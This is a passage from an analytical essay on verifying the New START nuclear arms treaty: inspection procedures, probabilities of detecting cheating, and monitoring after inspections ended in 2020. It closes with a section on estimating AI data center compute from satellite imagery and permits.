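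### A Type One inspection

Ten of the 18 annual inspections, called Type One, took place at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. Inspectors counted warheads only on these visits. The other eight, called Type Two, covered sites that had only non-deployed weapons, and also checked that the host had converted or eliminated the weapons it said it had.

In Gottemoeller's description of such a visit, an American team lands in Russia and within four hours names the base it wants to see. The base then has an hour to stop moving missiles and launchers out. When the team arrives, the Russians tell it how many reentry vehicles are on each deployed missile there. The inspectors pick one missile and watch it continuously while the Russians prepare it. They examine the covers that will hide the details of the warheads, then look at the front of the missile and count the reentry vehicles.

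The host has five hours to take inspectors to a missile on a mobile launcher and twelve hours to take them to a silo. If it uses rigid covers, it must already have shown that type of cover to the other side and let them measure it, a rule that grew out of quarrels under START. Smith (2020) writes in *Verification After the New START Treaty* that inspectors used radiation sensors to count the warheads. Gottemoeller and the Senate committee describe a narrower use, confirming that an object the host calls non-nuclear is non-nuclear. Gottemoeller, who negotiated the procedure, is probably right, although Smith had drafted a classified report on the treaty for the Senate Intelligence Committee.

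The host has to give a warhead count for every missile before it knows which one the inspectors will choose. Suppose Russia had put 100 more warheads on its missiles than it declared. If its officers gave the true counts at each base, American analysts could add them up over several visits and notice that the sum did not fit the declared total. To hide the extra warheads, the officers would have to give a false count for each missile that carried them, and the inspectors might choose one of those missiles the same day. Hiding warheads under START would not have required false counts, because the host did not have to say how many warheads each missile carried.

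A cheater might instead keep the extra warheads on missiles that were away from base, on patrol in submarines or on trucks. The Senate committee thought this would be difficult to sustain, because equipment needs maintenance and crews need training, so every unit eventually returns to base, where inspectors may be present. The committee added that inspectors could read the serial number of each missile at a base and so notice which ones were always absent. But the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* allowed inspectors to read the numbers only on the deployed missile they had picked and on every non-deployed missile at the site. For the other deployed missiles, they mostly had to rely on what the host told them.

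### What ten checks can find

The chance of catching a cheater depends little on the share of the force inspected, though Bond was right that ten missiles were a tiny share. The Federation of American Scientists' *Responding to Senator Bond on New START* explains why. If a fraction *f* of the missiles carry undeclared warheads and inspectors choose at random, one check misses the cheating with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* checks all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one such missile is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which does not depend on the size of the force.

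| Share of missiles with undeclared warheads | 10 checks (one year) | 50 checks (five years) | 100 checks (ten years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula slightly understates the chance of detection in a small force, because inspectors don't need to check the same missile twice. If 10 percent of the missiles are bad, ten checks have a 67 percent chance of finding at least one in a force of 100 and a 65 percent chance in a force of 10,000. Bond's "2 to 3 percent" is therefore a poor guide to what the inspections could achieve.

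Small violations are the hardest to find, but they matter least. If a country had 400 missiles and put three extra warheads on each one that broke the rules, cheating on 2 percent of them would add 24 warheads, and cheating on 20 percent would add 240, or about 15 percent of the treaty limit. Inspectors would probably miss the first scheme in any one year but probably catch the second. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that even a 10 percent difference in warheads would matter militarily, since the number the United States has ready to fire changes by about that much whenever a missile submarine begins or ends a patrol.

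The critics also argued that verification becomes more important at lower warhead levels, and a speaker in the next day's Congressional Record (2010) quoted John Bolton, a former ambassador to the United Nations, as saying so. That seems right, since 100 hidden warheads would add less than 2 percent to a force of 6,000 but more than 6 percent to a force of 1,550. But they would also sit on a larger share of the smaller force's missiles, so each random check would be more likely to find them.

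The formula overstates the inspections' effectiveness in some ways. It assumes that all ten Type One visits go to missile bases, although some went to bomber bases, and that the covers never prevent an accurate count. Inspectors also choose a base before they choose a missile, so a host that could predict the base would have better odds than the table suggests.

Bond's point about excuses weakens the result further. The Senate committee partly agreed with him. It wrote that if some missiles of a type carry few warheads and others carry more, it would be hard to infer systematic cheating from a single wrong figure, but easier from several. Suppose Washington would accept one wrong count as a mistake and act only on a second. If 10 percent of the missiles were wrongly declared, the chance of finding at least two in ten checks would be 26 percent, compared with 65 percent for finding at least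 one. The chance of finding at least two rises to 97 percent after fifty checks, which would take five years. Smith later suggested telling Russia in advance that the United States would treat any discrepancy as a violation of the warhead limit. This would restore the higher odds, but a clerical error could then cause a crisis.

### The price of being caught

Detection deters a government only if being caught would harm it. Let *D* be the chance of detection, *L* the penalty for a cheater who is caught and *G* the gain for one who is not. A government can expect to lose by cheating if *D* × *L* is greater than (1 − *D*) × *G*. With an 18 percent chance of detection, the penalty has to be about four and a half times the gain. At 65 percent, it has to be a little over half the gain, and at 89 percent about an eighth.

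The Senate committee had a mainly military penalty in mind. The United States planned to deploy its missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry, and could load more if it caught Russia cheating. Russia had less spare room on its missiles and had worried about the American reserve throughout the negotiations. A secret Russian advantage might therefore have provoked a larger American increase.

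Russia probably had little to gain from cheating. The committee thought that Russia would shrink its forces with or without a treaty because it could not afford to keep them. If Moscow wanted more missiles, it could build them openly up to the limit. New START also let it store as many spare warheads as it liked. In Bond's example, Russia could test a missile with six warheads, deploy it with one and keep the other five nearby, ready to load in a crisis. According to Smith, American intelligence agencies thought cheating on the warhead limit unlikely partly because storing spare warheads legally was more attractive.

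As under START I, inspections deserve less credit for deterrence if the motive to cheat was weak. Smith, a severe critic of the treaty, conceded in 2020 that the Russians appeared to have kept to it. He added that nobody can really know, since the United States has "never found anything successfully hidden."

While the Senate was debating New START, Russia was secretly developing the 9M729, a missile that violated the INF Treaty. Inspections under the INF Treaty had already ended. New START did have inspections, and as far as anyone can tell, Russia kept to its central limits. This difference fits the theory that inspections deter violations, but Russia also had a stronger motive to break the INF Treaty, which could explain it equally well.

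Bond also asked why the limits mattered. The State Department had argued that even large-scale Russian cheating would have little effect on America's ability to retaliate, because American submarines at sea would survive an attack however many warheads Russia had. If no amount of cheating was militarily significant, Bond said, it was hard to see what the treaty was worth. This was a real weakness in the administration's argument, because a standard that requires detecting only militarily significant cheating is easy to meet if officials think almost no cheating is significant. The better answer was Chilton's argument that accurate figures would help the United States avoid building too much or too little.

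### What the inspectors added to the satellites

In the formula from the SALT period, inspectors add (1 − *p*)*q* to the chance of detecting a violation, where *p* is the satellites' chance of detecting it and *q* is the inspectors' independent chance. Suppose *q* was 0.5 under New START. If the satellites had a 0.9 chance of detecting new silos and a 0.1 chance of detecting extra warheads, inspectors would add 0.05 for the silos and 0.45 for the warheads.

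These values are illustrations, since no government publishes the real ones. For warheads, though, the sampling formula gives some idea of *q*. Ten random checks have about a 50 percent chance of finding a scheme that involves 7 percent of the missiles. The assumption of independence is also rough. A country skilled at hiding things from satellites may also be skilled at hiding them from inspectors, which would reduce what inspections add. But a satellite picture of unusual activity at a base can help inspectors decide where to go, as intelligence did in Iraq.

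Bond's best point was that satellites cannot count loaded warheads, which is why inspectors added so much under New START. He saw this as a fault in the treaty, because he and Smith wanted limits that the United States could check by itself. START's counting rule had come close to that, at least for missiles in silos and submarines. The Federation of American Scientists replied that this method used launchers as a stand-in for missiles and missiles as a stand-in for warheads, and that the result might be off by a third. The American declaration of July 2009 had shown that START's figures were sometimes off by more.

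The two sides in the Senate were choosing between an artificial number that satellites could mostly verify and a more accurate one that required visits. What inspectors add therefore depends on what a treaty limits as well as on how good the satellites are. If New START had kept the old rule, the same ten visits would have helped much less in checking its central limit.

Inspections could not help with weapons that the treaty left unlimited. Smith was especially worried about spare mobile missiles. START had capped them, and monitors at Votkinsk had counted new ones leaving the plant. Under New START, Russia could build and store any number. The United States had given up the monitoring partly to save money, although in 1991 the Pentagon had put the cost of operating the INF monitoring at Votkinsk and in Utah at $12.4 million a year. Russia also opposed continuing it, because it had no similar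 plant to monitor in the United States. In place of the monitors, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left a factory, so that an American satellite could observe it.

### Known numbers and worst cases

Chilton's argument was about predictability, which means planning against known numbers instead of the worst case. In February 2018, when the treaty's limits took effect, Russia declared 1,444 deployed warheads. Smith cites an estimate that Russia's missiles could carry about a third more warheads than they did. An American planner who could count the missiles but not the warheads might have had to allow for roughly 1,900. Over several years, that difference could affect decisions about submarines and missiles that take decades to build and use.

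The declared figure did not remove all of this uncertainty. Russia could legally have filled the empty places with stored warheads in a crisis, and a cautious planner had to allow for that. But the planner knew the starting point and could hope for some warning of a change. Chilton said the spare capacity on American missiles also gave him some confidence.

There is some evidence that visits reduce exaggerated fears. The Senate committee writes that some pre-START estimates of Soviet weapons production proved too high after inspectors had visited the bases, but it gives no figures and admits that the end of the Cold War also changed American perceptions. *New START Verification* (Thielmann 2010) gives a more specific case. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency published a drawing of a Soviet ground-based laser of a kind that might have violated the ABM Treaty. American scientists visited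 the suspected site at Sary Shagan in 1989 and concluded that the Reagan administration had vastly exaggerated what Soviet lasers could do. Like the visit to Krasnoyarsk, this was a special visit, not a routine inspection. Neither account names a weapon that the United States decided not to build because of what inspectors saw.

Most of the numbers that planners used came from the data exchange, and inspectors checked a small sample of them.

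| Fact | How the United States first learned it | What inspectors added |
|---|---|---|
| Number, type and location of missiles and bombers | Declarations every six months, and notifications of most changes within five days | Spot checks at bases, including some serial numbers |
| A new missile leaving a factory | Notification 48 hours ahead | Nothing at the gate; a satellite could watch |
| Total number of deployed warheads | Declarations | Counts on up to ten missiles a year |
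| Number of warheads on a particular missile | Briefing at the start of a Type One inspection | The briefing itself, and a count on one missile |

According to the Senate committee, the database gave warhead totals by type of missile, but Russia disclosed the number on each missile only to inspectors at the base. Without inspections, the United States would have lost both the count for each missile and the means of checking it.

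Otherwise, inspectors made declared numbers believable, as they had with the 654 SS-20s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), their job was to confirm information from the data exchanges. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) likewise says that the data gave a very detailed picture of both forces and that inspections let each side confirm it. Satellites could also confirm some of the data, such as the number of silos at a declared base, but not the number of warheads. After inspections had stopped, the department told Congress that it could no longer precisely verify how many warheads Russia had deployed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

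### Nine years of full quotas

By February 2018 the two countries had carried out 252 inspections and exchanged more than 14,700 notifications, the Arms Control Association reports. Both countries were within the limits. Russia had 1,444 warheads on 527 deployed missiles and bombers, and the United States had 1,350 on 652. Russia complained about how the United States had converted some Trident II launchers and B-52H bombers. It had made a similar complaint about the B-1 under START.

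The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reports 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications from the start of the treaty to March 2020. That is about one inspection every ten days and six notifications a day, so each side received updates on the other's forces far more often through notifications than through inspections.

Both countries also appear to have used every inspection they were allowed, including in the years after Russia seized Crimea, when they were cooperating on little else. Each could carry out 18 a year, for a combined 36. Seven years at that rate make 252 inspections, and nine years plus the four inspections in early 2020 make 328, matching the reported totals. This suggests that both governments valued the visits. Habit may explain some of this, and neither side would have wanted to look less vigilant than the other. But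 the visits cost money and interrupted work at the bases, and it is unlikely that both militaries would have kept using the full quota if they had been learning nothing.

In the nine years before the coronavirus pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, American teams could have counted the warheads on as many as 90 Russian missiles. If 2 percent of the force had carried undeclared warheads throughout, 90 random checks would have had about an 84 percent chance of finding at least one such missile.

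## US–Russian monitoring without inspectors, 2020 to 2026

In March 2020 the United States and Russia paused New START inspections because of the coronavirus, and they never resumed. Russia stopped sending data and notifications on February 28, 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Declarations therefore continued for almost three years after the last inspection, whereas both had stopped together when START I lapsed in 2009. That period is the closest thing in the nuclear record to an experiment on what inspectors add.

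The Senate had required the State Department to report on Russian compliance by January 31 each year. The public versions show what American officials thought they could conclude as each measure ended.

| Year covered | Inspections | Russian data and notifications | American conclusion about Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Until March | Yes | Russia certified as complying with the treaty |
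| 2021 | None | Yes | Russia certified as complying with the treaty |
| 2022 | None | Yes | Unable to determine that Russia stayed within the limit all year; probably below it at year's end |
| 2023 | None | Until February 28 | Russia "likely did not exceed" the limit |
| 2024 | None | None | High confidence of no large-scale excess; possibly a small excess for part of the year |
| 2025 | None | None | No public finding known |

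### Declarations without inspectors

Until February 2023, American analysts received the same declarations and notifications as before. They had lost only the inspections, including the Type One visits that checked warheads.

Despite this loss, the State Department continued to certify Russian compliance for the first two years. It did so for 2020 despite some "implementation-related questions," which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* describes as unspecified, and again for 2021, when there were no inspections at all. Schneider (2022), a former Pentagon official who had been responsible for verification policy, quotes the second certification in *Trust Without Verification* as an example of what he considered the wrong approach to arms control.

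The verdict changed for 2022. According to The Washington Times (2023), the report gave two reasons: Russia was very close to the limit, and without inspections the United States could not spot-check Russia's figures. There were no inspections in 2021 either, so Russia's closeness to the limit probably explains the change. Russia declared 1,458 warheads in September 2021 and 1,549 in September 2022, against a limit of 1,550. An undercount of two warheads would have put Russia over the limit in 2022, compared with 93 in 2021.

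By August 2022, American officials had less reason to trust Moscow than in 2021, when both governments were still observing an agreed pause in inspections. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February, and in August it refused to let American inspectors return. The Arms Control Association reports that the Russian Foreign Ministry accused the United States of trying to hold an inspection without prior notice and on terms that gave it "unilateral advantages." According to the association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*, a State Department spokesman replied that American sanctions did not prevent Russian inspectors from working in the United States. The commission that handled such disputes had last met in October 2021, according to Defense News' *US accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms control treaty* (2023).

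Inspectors would have only partly solved the problem in 2022. If Russia had 500 missiles and one carried two more warheads than declared, bringing the total to 1,551, ten random checks would have had a 2 percent chance of finding that missile. The total also changes between declarations. The United States declared 1,389 warheads in September 2021, 1,515 six months later and 1,420 six months after that, presumably in large part because submarines were entering and leaving maintenance. If Russian numbers changed similarly, Russia could have exceeded the 1,550 limit for a few weeks without intending to, and even a full year of inspections would probably not have shown it.

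Inspectors would have helped with a different question, whether Russia's declarations were generally honest. The report on 2022 said the United States had "less confidence in the accuracy" of the Russian declaration, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*. Russia's declared total was one below the limit, which invites suspicion, but a government that wanted to deceive could have attracted less attention by declaring 1,480.

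The loss of inspections had little military importance at first. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the State Department thought Russia was probably under the limit at the end of 2022 and that any excess earlier in the year was not militarily significant. Remote intelligence and unchecked declarations were good enough by the standard of the SALT years, when the United States wanted to catch only violations that mattered militarily, but they could not establish that Russia had kept to the limit.

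### After the data stopped

Vladimir Putin announced on February 21, 2023, that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and the United Kingdom into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. Morić and Korda also quote him complaining that the Americans "keep trying to get to our nuclear facilities," which resembles the Soviet objection to inspectors before 1986.

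Russia said it would continue to respect the treaty's numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, but stopped sharing its own detailed data in March 2023 and its notifications in June. It still published its totals, including 1,419 deployed warheads for March 2023. Both countries also continued to notify each other of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

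Specialists expected the loss of inspections to affect warhead counts most. The Deep Cuts Commission judged in *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) that each side could probably still count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence, but would become less sure over time about deployed warheads. In mid-2023, the State Department similarly saw no significant Russian activity above the treaty's limits but expected its confidence to "diminish over time," according to Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*.

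The department's findings did not become steadily less confident as it lost data. For 2023, when it had data for only the first two months, it judged that Russia had "likely" stayed within the limit. That sounds more reassuring than its finding for 2022, when it had a full year of data. Russia may have moved further below the limit, or American intelligence may have had a better view of its forces, but the public reports do not show which. Either way, American confidence depended on more than the treaty measures.

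### The report of January 2025

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, issued in January 2025 and covering 2024, gives the fullest public account of what the measures had provided. The department found that Russia had broken the treaty by refusing inspections, commission meetings and any agreement to exchange missile-test measurements, and by withholding notifications and data. It treated the warhead limit separately, as "a serious compliance concern." It had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits, but judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number for part of that time.

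The department had no Russian declarations for 2024, so it must have based this estimate on remote intelligence and older data. The wording suggests a range of error that included the limit and extended a little above it. Anything more exact is in a classified annex.

According to the report, three kinds of information were missing. The twice-yearly declarations had given the total number of deployed warheads, the totals for land-based and submarine missiles, and the number at each base. Notifications had told the Americans when missiles went into or out of service. When a missile went into storage or a submarine went into long maintenance, the warheads on it no longer counted. Type One inspections had provided the number of warheads on each missile at a base, and inspectors had counted the warheads on up to ten missiles a year. Satellites and other national technical means "are not able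 to provide on their own" the information from these three sources.

The department added that the risk of discovery during a Type One inspection "can also act as a deterrent" against false declarations, but it offered no evidence of this. Inspections can deter false declarations only if a government has to make declarations. In 2024 Russia was declaring nothing, so inspectors alone could have checked only the figures given to them at each base. From 2020 to 2022, Russia could have made false declarations with little fear of an inspection, but no public evidence shows that it did.

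Some of this report's findings support scepticism about inspections. Although no American had inspected a Russian base for almost five years, and Russia had sent no data for almost two, the United States could still rule out a large excess with high confidence. It also judged that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security and that no dangerous strategic imbalance existed. According to the report, restoring inspections, data and notifications would not have removed all uncertainty about the number of Russian warheads.

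The same report also supports the case for inspections. The United States could not say whether Russia was keeping to the treaty's central limit, and the report calls the missing measures "uniquely valuable" for determining this. The officials behind the high-confidence judgment had years of earlier inspections and declarations to work from, the last from September 2022. That knowledge would have become less useful as Russia replaced missiles and moved warheads.

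The disagreement is largely about the size of violation that verification has to catch. The report is good evidence that remote intelligence can detect a large Russian buildup, though it never defines "large-scale." It is equally good evidence that remote intelligence cannot check a warhead total to within a few units. It is weaker evidence for the value of inspections in particular, because it discusses them together with declarations and notifications, which had supplied most of the missing facts it lists. The finding for 2022 isolates the effect of inspections better, since they were the only one of the three missing then.

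The department blamed Russia for breaking the treaty, which gave it a reason to stress what the United States had lost. But it was also assuring the Senate that the country remained safe, so it had to avoid causing alarm. These motives don't make the report wrong, but they may partly explain why it balanced the two messages so carefully.

### How a satellite might notice extra warheads

Confidence about large-scale activity is high, even though cameras cannot see through a nose cone, partly because loading weapons takes time and equipment. Morić and Korda cite a 2000 Sandia National Laboratories study, which estimated that it took about 12 hours to load Russia's largest missile, the SS-18, into its silo. The work requires guards, cranes and heavy vehicles. A camera with a resolution of 2.5 to 4.5 meters can make out the vehicles, and one with a resolution of 1.2 to 2.5 meters can detect an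 open silo door. Commercial satellites achieve a resolution of 30 centimeters.

Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a crew can try to work between passes, but this becomes harder as the number of satellites grows. Clouds and darkness, which Perry complained about in 1977, are also less of an obstacle, because synthetic aperture radar satellites send out their own microwaves and record the echoes.

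A large violation therefore gives satellites many chances to detect it. If satellites had a 5 percent chance of noticing any one reloading operation, they would have about a 23 percent chance of noticing at least one of five, and more than a 99 percent chance of noticing at least one of 100. Analysts who saw an operation could not tell what the crew did, and a government could call it maintenance. They would look for an unusual number of operations, which also makes large schemes easier to catch than small ones.

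As with random inspections, the satellites' own chance of detecting extra warheads, *p* in the formula for what inspectors add, depends on how many missiles are overloaded. It is very low for one missile and probably much higher for a hundred.

### The proposal for inspections from orbit

Morić and Korda published their proposal in November 2025, three months before New START expired. They thought a new treaty with inspections was out of reach, mainly because Russia would not accept inspections. They proposed keeping New START's limits, resuming declarations and notifications, and barring interference with satellites. Each country would also take steps to make the other's satellite monitoring easier, which they call "cooperative technical means." The arrangement could be informal and need no ratification, and other nuclear states could join.

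Launchers would be the easiest to monitor by satellite. In two months of 2021, private analysts using commercial images found hundreds of new missile silos in northern China, a country that had never built them on that scale. Mobile launchers, submarines and bombers come from a few well-known assembly buildings that satellites can watch. The proposal adds measures for three harder questions: whether a launcher holds a missile, which launcher it is, and how many warheads the missile carries.

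To check whether a launcher held a missile, the inspecting side would choose a silo or submarine and a time, and the host would open the lid as a satellite passed. The satellite's camera would need enough resolution to tell a full silo from an empty one. Morić and Korda show a commercial image of open submarine tubes with five bumps inside, which could be missile canisters or seals against water. Government satellites take sharper images. In August 2019 Donald Trump posted a secret American photograph of an Iranian launch site, and private analysts worked out that the satellite had a resolution of at least 10 centimeters. That is about three times as sharp as most of the best commercial images, although some companies now sell images that they say are equivalent to 15 centimeters.

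Even with sharp images, a host could deceive the other side by placing an inflatable dummy in an empty silo, or by covering a missile to make its silo look empty. Morić and Korda suggest lighting the inside of the silo, painting the missile's nose in distinctive colors and putting radar reflectors in empty silos. These steps would make honest displays easier to read but would do less against a determined cheat, who could paint a dummy too. An open silo lid also would not show how many warheads are under the nose cone.

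Each launcher and bomber would carry its own identifying code, large enough to read from space. Radar satellites would detect movement in any weather, software would count the aircraft, and a sharper camera would read the codes when the sky was clear. Because satellites need not give warning, this would fix a weakness of New START, which gave a base an hour to stop moving its launchers after inspectors named it. Morić and Korda write that this was often enough time for Russia to drive mobile launchers out, as American inspectors observed.

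A code painted on a launcher for satellites to read is easier to copy than the markings that inspectors read at close range. Satellites would expose two launchers with the same code only if they saw both at nearly the same time. The count would leave out launchers that were on patrol or indoors. If the host country used a simpler mark for each base instead of a code for each vehicle, analysts could count the launchers on display but could not track individual ones. A code also would not show whether a canister held a missile, which inspectors under the INF Treaty could check by having one opened.

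### Reentry vehicles seen from above

In the boldest part of the proposal, the inspecting side would choose a missile, the host would remove the cover from its front section, and a satellite would photograph the reentry vehicles that carry its warheads. Morić and Korda argue that the host would not need to shroud the reentry vehicles, because a camera hundreds of kilometers away could not record a warhead's exact dimensions or materials. Doing without shrouds would avoid the disputes over them that arose under START.

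They illustrate the idea with photographs taken on the ground, which do not show that a satellite could make the count. They also reprint an American table from 1996 that gives some reason for doubt. It lists 3 centimeters as the resolution needed to describe nuclear weapons components in detail, a level of analysis that includes counting equipment. Counting large, deliberately uncovered cones should be easier. A government satellite might manage it in good weather, but the claim needs testing.

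The camera also could not distinguish a real warhead from a decoy, whereas New START's inspectors had radiation detectors to check objects that the host called non-nuclear. A warhead emits far too few neutrons to measure from orbit. Morić and Korda reply that a satellite count would still give an upper limit, and that a host has little reason to pass off decoys as warheads. This is a good answer for checking a cap on warheads, since counting every cone as a warhead can only overstate the total. But a country that deployed decoys would have to accept an inflated count or ask the other side to take its word.

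A more serious problem is that the host could remove a reentry vehicle before the satellite takes its photograph. If the host moved a missile's front section elsewhere for the count, New START let inspectors keep watching the vehicles and equipment that lifted and carried it, so that nobody could remove or replace reentry vehicles on the way. A satellite would see the front section only briefly. The host would need enough notice of which missile to uncover to bring in a crew and a crane, and the crew could also use the crane to remove a reentry vehicle. Morić and Korda think the notice would be too short for that, but they acknowledge that satellites cannot yet watch a site continuously and that small deceptions would remain possible.

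They expect to make up some of the difference by checking more often, which is possible because nobody has to travel and the base can keep working. If 10 percent of missiles carry undeclared warheads and an on-site count always detects them, ten visits have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. Forty satellite checks that each detect an overloaded missile only a quarter of the time have about a 64 percent chance. This assumes that the satellites' failures are random, like those caused by cloud. Repeated checks would not help if the host had a way to deceive the satellites every time.

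Morić and Korda also suggest returning to a counting rule, which could avoid all this if the two governments accepted artificial totals like those of START I.

Satellites might be able to monitor warhead stores, which New START's inspectors could not do because the treaty never let them inside. Comparing radar echoes from two satellite passes can reveal where the ground has changed in between. Morić and Korda show tracks that military vehicles left near Yelnya, in western Russia, before the invasion of Ukraine. They suggest covering the roads to a store with compacted sand, or laying metal chains across them, so that any truck would leave a mark visible to the radar. Analysts could then tell that something had left the site but not what it was, and they might still miss the removal of a few weapons.

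### Did remote monitoring suffice for two years?

Morić and Korda base part of their case on the State Department's January 2025 report. They infer from it that remote monitoring could detect significant violations for two years or more after inspections ended, even without the two countries' cooperation. But two years is roughly the time between Russia's suspension of the treaty, when it stopped sending data, and the report. The last inspections took place in March 2020, almost five years before the report.

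Correcting the date helps the paper's argument in one way, because the Americans had gone much longer without inspectors than it says. But Russia was still cooperating for most of that time by sending declarations and thousands of notifications. By the end of 2024, the United States had gone about 22 months without any of the treaty's measures.

A deeper weakness of the inference is that nobody has shown that Russia committed a large violation in those years, so there is no known case to test whether the United States would have detected one. The report shows that American officials believed they would have. They had good grounds for believing this about silos and submarines, and Morić and Korda say that their claim applies particularly to delivery vehicles. But the same report says that the United States could not rule out a small excess of warheads.

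Besides using satellites, American intelligence also intercepts signals and recruits agents, and its best cameras are sharper than anything on the market. A country that relied on commercial images could not assume it would do as well. Morić and Korda accept that their scheme would at first be less likely to detect violations than one with inspectors, but hope it would catch up as analysts learned the other side's routines. They understate what inspectors did when they write that a warhead count on a single missile had no declared value to compare with. The State Department describes such a comparison, as do Morić and Korda themselves a few pages earlier.

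The scheme proposed in *Inspections without Inspectors* would have avoided some of what went wrong after 2020, because neither a pandemic nor a dispute over sanctions and travel would have stopped satellites. But it requires more of the host than its title may suggest. The host would have to open silos, paint codes, uncover reentry vehicles and declare the numbers that the satellites are meant to check. In February 2023 Russia stopped sending even data and notifications, which require no visits or travel, so it would probably have kept its silos closed too. The United States would still have had its ordinary satellites, with the same abilities and gaps as before.

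### The treaty's end and the Shenzhen summit

On September 22, 2025, Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump said in October that this sounded "like a good idea," but told the New York Times in January, "if it expires, it expires," according to a fact sheet by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* reports that the United States never responded to the offer, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Putin's offer would have kept the limits without restoring inspections or data sharing, so the United States would have remained uncertain, as it was in 2024.

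The State Department's duty to report lapsed when New START expired. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Has Expired. Congress’s Oversight Tools Shouldn’t* describes another requirement that lapsed then, to certify each year that American satellites and other NTM were sufficient to monitor Russian compliance. A report on 2025 was due five days before the treaty ended, but it is unclear whether the department issued one. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, written after the expiry, still relies on the report on 2024 for the American view of Russia's warheads.

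Since February 2026 neither country has had a legal limit on its deployed warheads. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Moscow would keep to the old limits if Washington did. *State Department Official*, an article on an antiwar news site, reports that Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official in charge of arms control, said when asked that he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to that effect. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Gottemoeller told the Armed Services Committee that if the United States began adding warheads, Russia could move ahead faster. Both countries could add hundreds of warheads to the missiles they already deploy without having to tell each other.

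The Trump administration wants a new agreement that includes China. China has more than 600 warheads, compared with over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and it insists that the other two make large cuts first. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed the subject in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, at the three countries' first joint summit. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they promised talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and that Xi proposed a channel for crisis communication. The joint declaration contained no timetable for negotiations, according to the Romanian newspaper Gândul's *Ce rămâne după summitul trilateral din Shenzhen*. The leaders announced no limits on warheads and no return to data exchanges or inspections.

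## What can be learned about AI facilities from outside

Most proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence would control compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months, usually in data centers that need as much electricity as a city. The data centers are large buildings on known sites, and analysts already monitor them by satellite without a treaty.

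Epoch AI's *Methodology* is a detailed public guide to how the research organization estimates the capacity of the largest AI data centers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the firm SemiAnalysis also has a model that relies on satellite images, but it sells the results to companies and does not publish the model.

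### From rooftop fans to chips

Epoch's analysts usually learn about a site from a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or another organization's database. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and found large buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Analysts can tell an AI data center from a warehouse by the combination of cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

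The cooling equipment gives the best clue to the building's power, because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip comes out as heat. In an image with a resolution of 30 centimeters, analysts can count the fans. Epoch has a statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, that converts the number and size of the fans into cooling capacity. The analysts then calculate the power available to the computing equipment, which they call IT power:

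IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts saw seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow stated in a permit for the towers implied a nearly identical figure.

Permits also help analysts estimate how much power a data center needs. American data centers normally need air quality permits because their backup generators burn diesel, and these permits list the generators' number and size. Some sites have far less backup power than they need at full load, so analysts compare several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates of total power per building, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

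To get the number of chips, analysts divide IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. They often don't know which chips are inside, so they infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. The last step gives the amount of training the site could do:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

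Utilization is the fraction of the chips' maximum speed that the work actually achieves.

### A worked example: Colossus 2

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI puts its IT power at about 946 MW, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. In November 2026, Colossus 2 ranked second in Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, behind a site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic.

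Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates the power drawn by the site's computing equipment from SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before it sells shares to the public. The filing lists a cluster of 110,000 chips drawing about 210 MW, a second of 110,000 drawing 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 drawing over 400 MW. Together they make at least 440,000 chips and 830 MW, or about 1.89 kilowatts per chip. Epoch adds 14 percent for computing equipment other than the chips, which gives 946 MW.

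This well-known "satellite" estimate is largely a company's declaration, which Epoch checked against images. The cooling equipment looked sufficient for about 850 MW and the power plant for about 900 MW. An analyst who had only the cooling estimate and the power per chip would have calculated about 395,000 chips, 10 percent below the company's count. Another tracker, Cleanview, puts the number at roughly 550,000.

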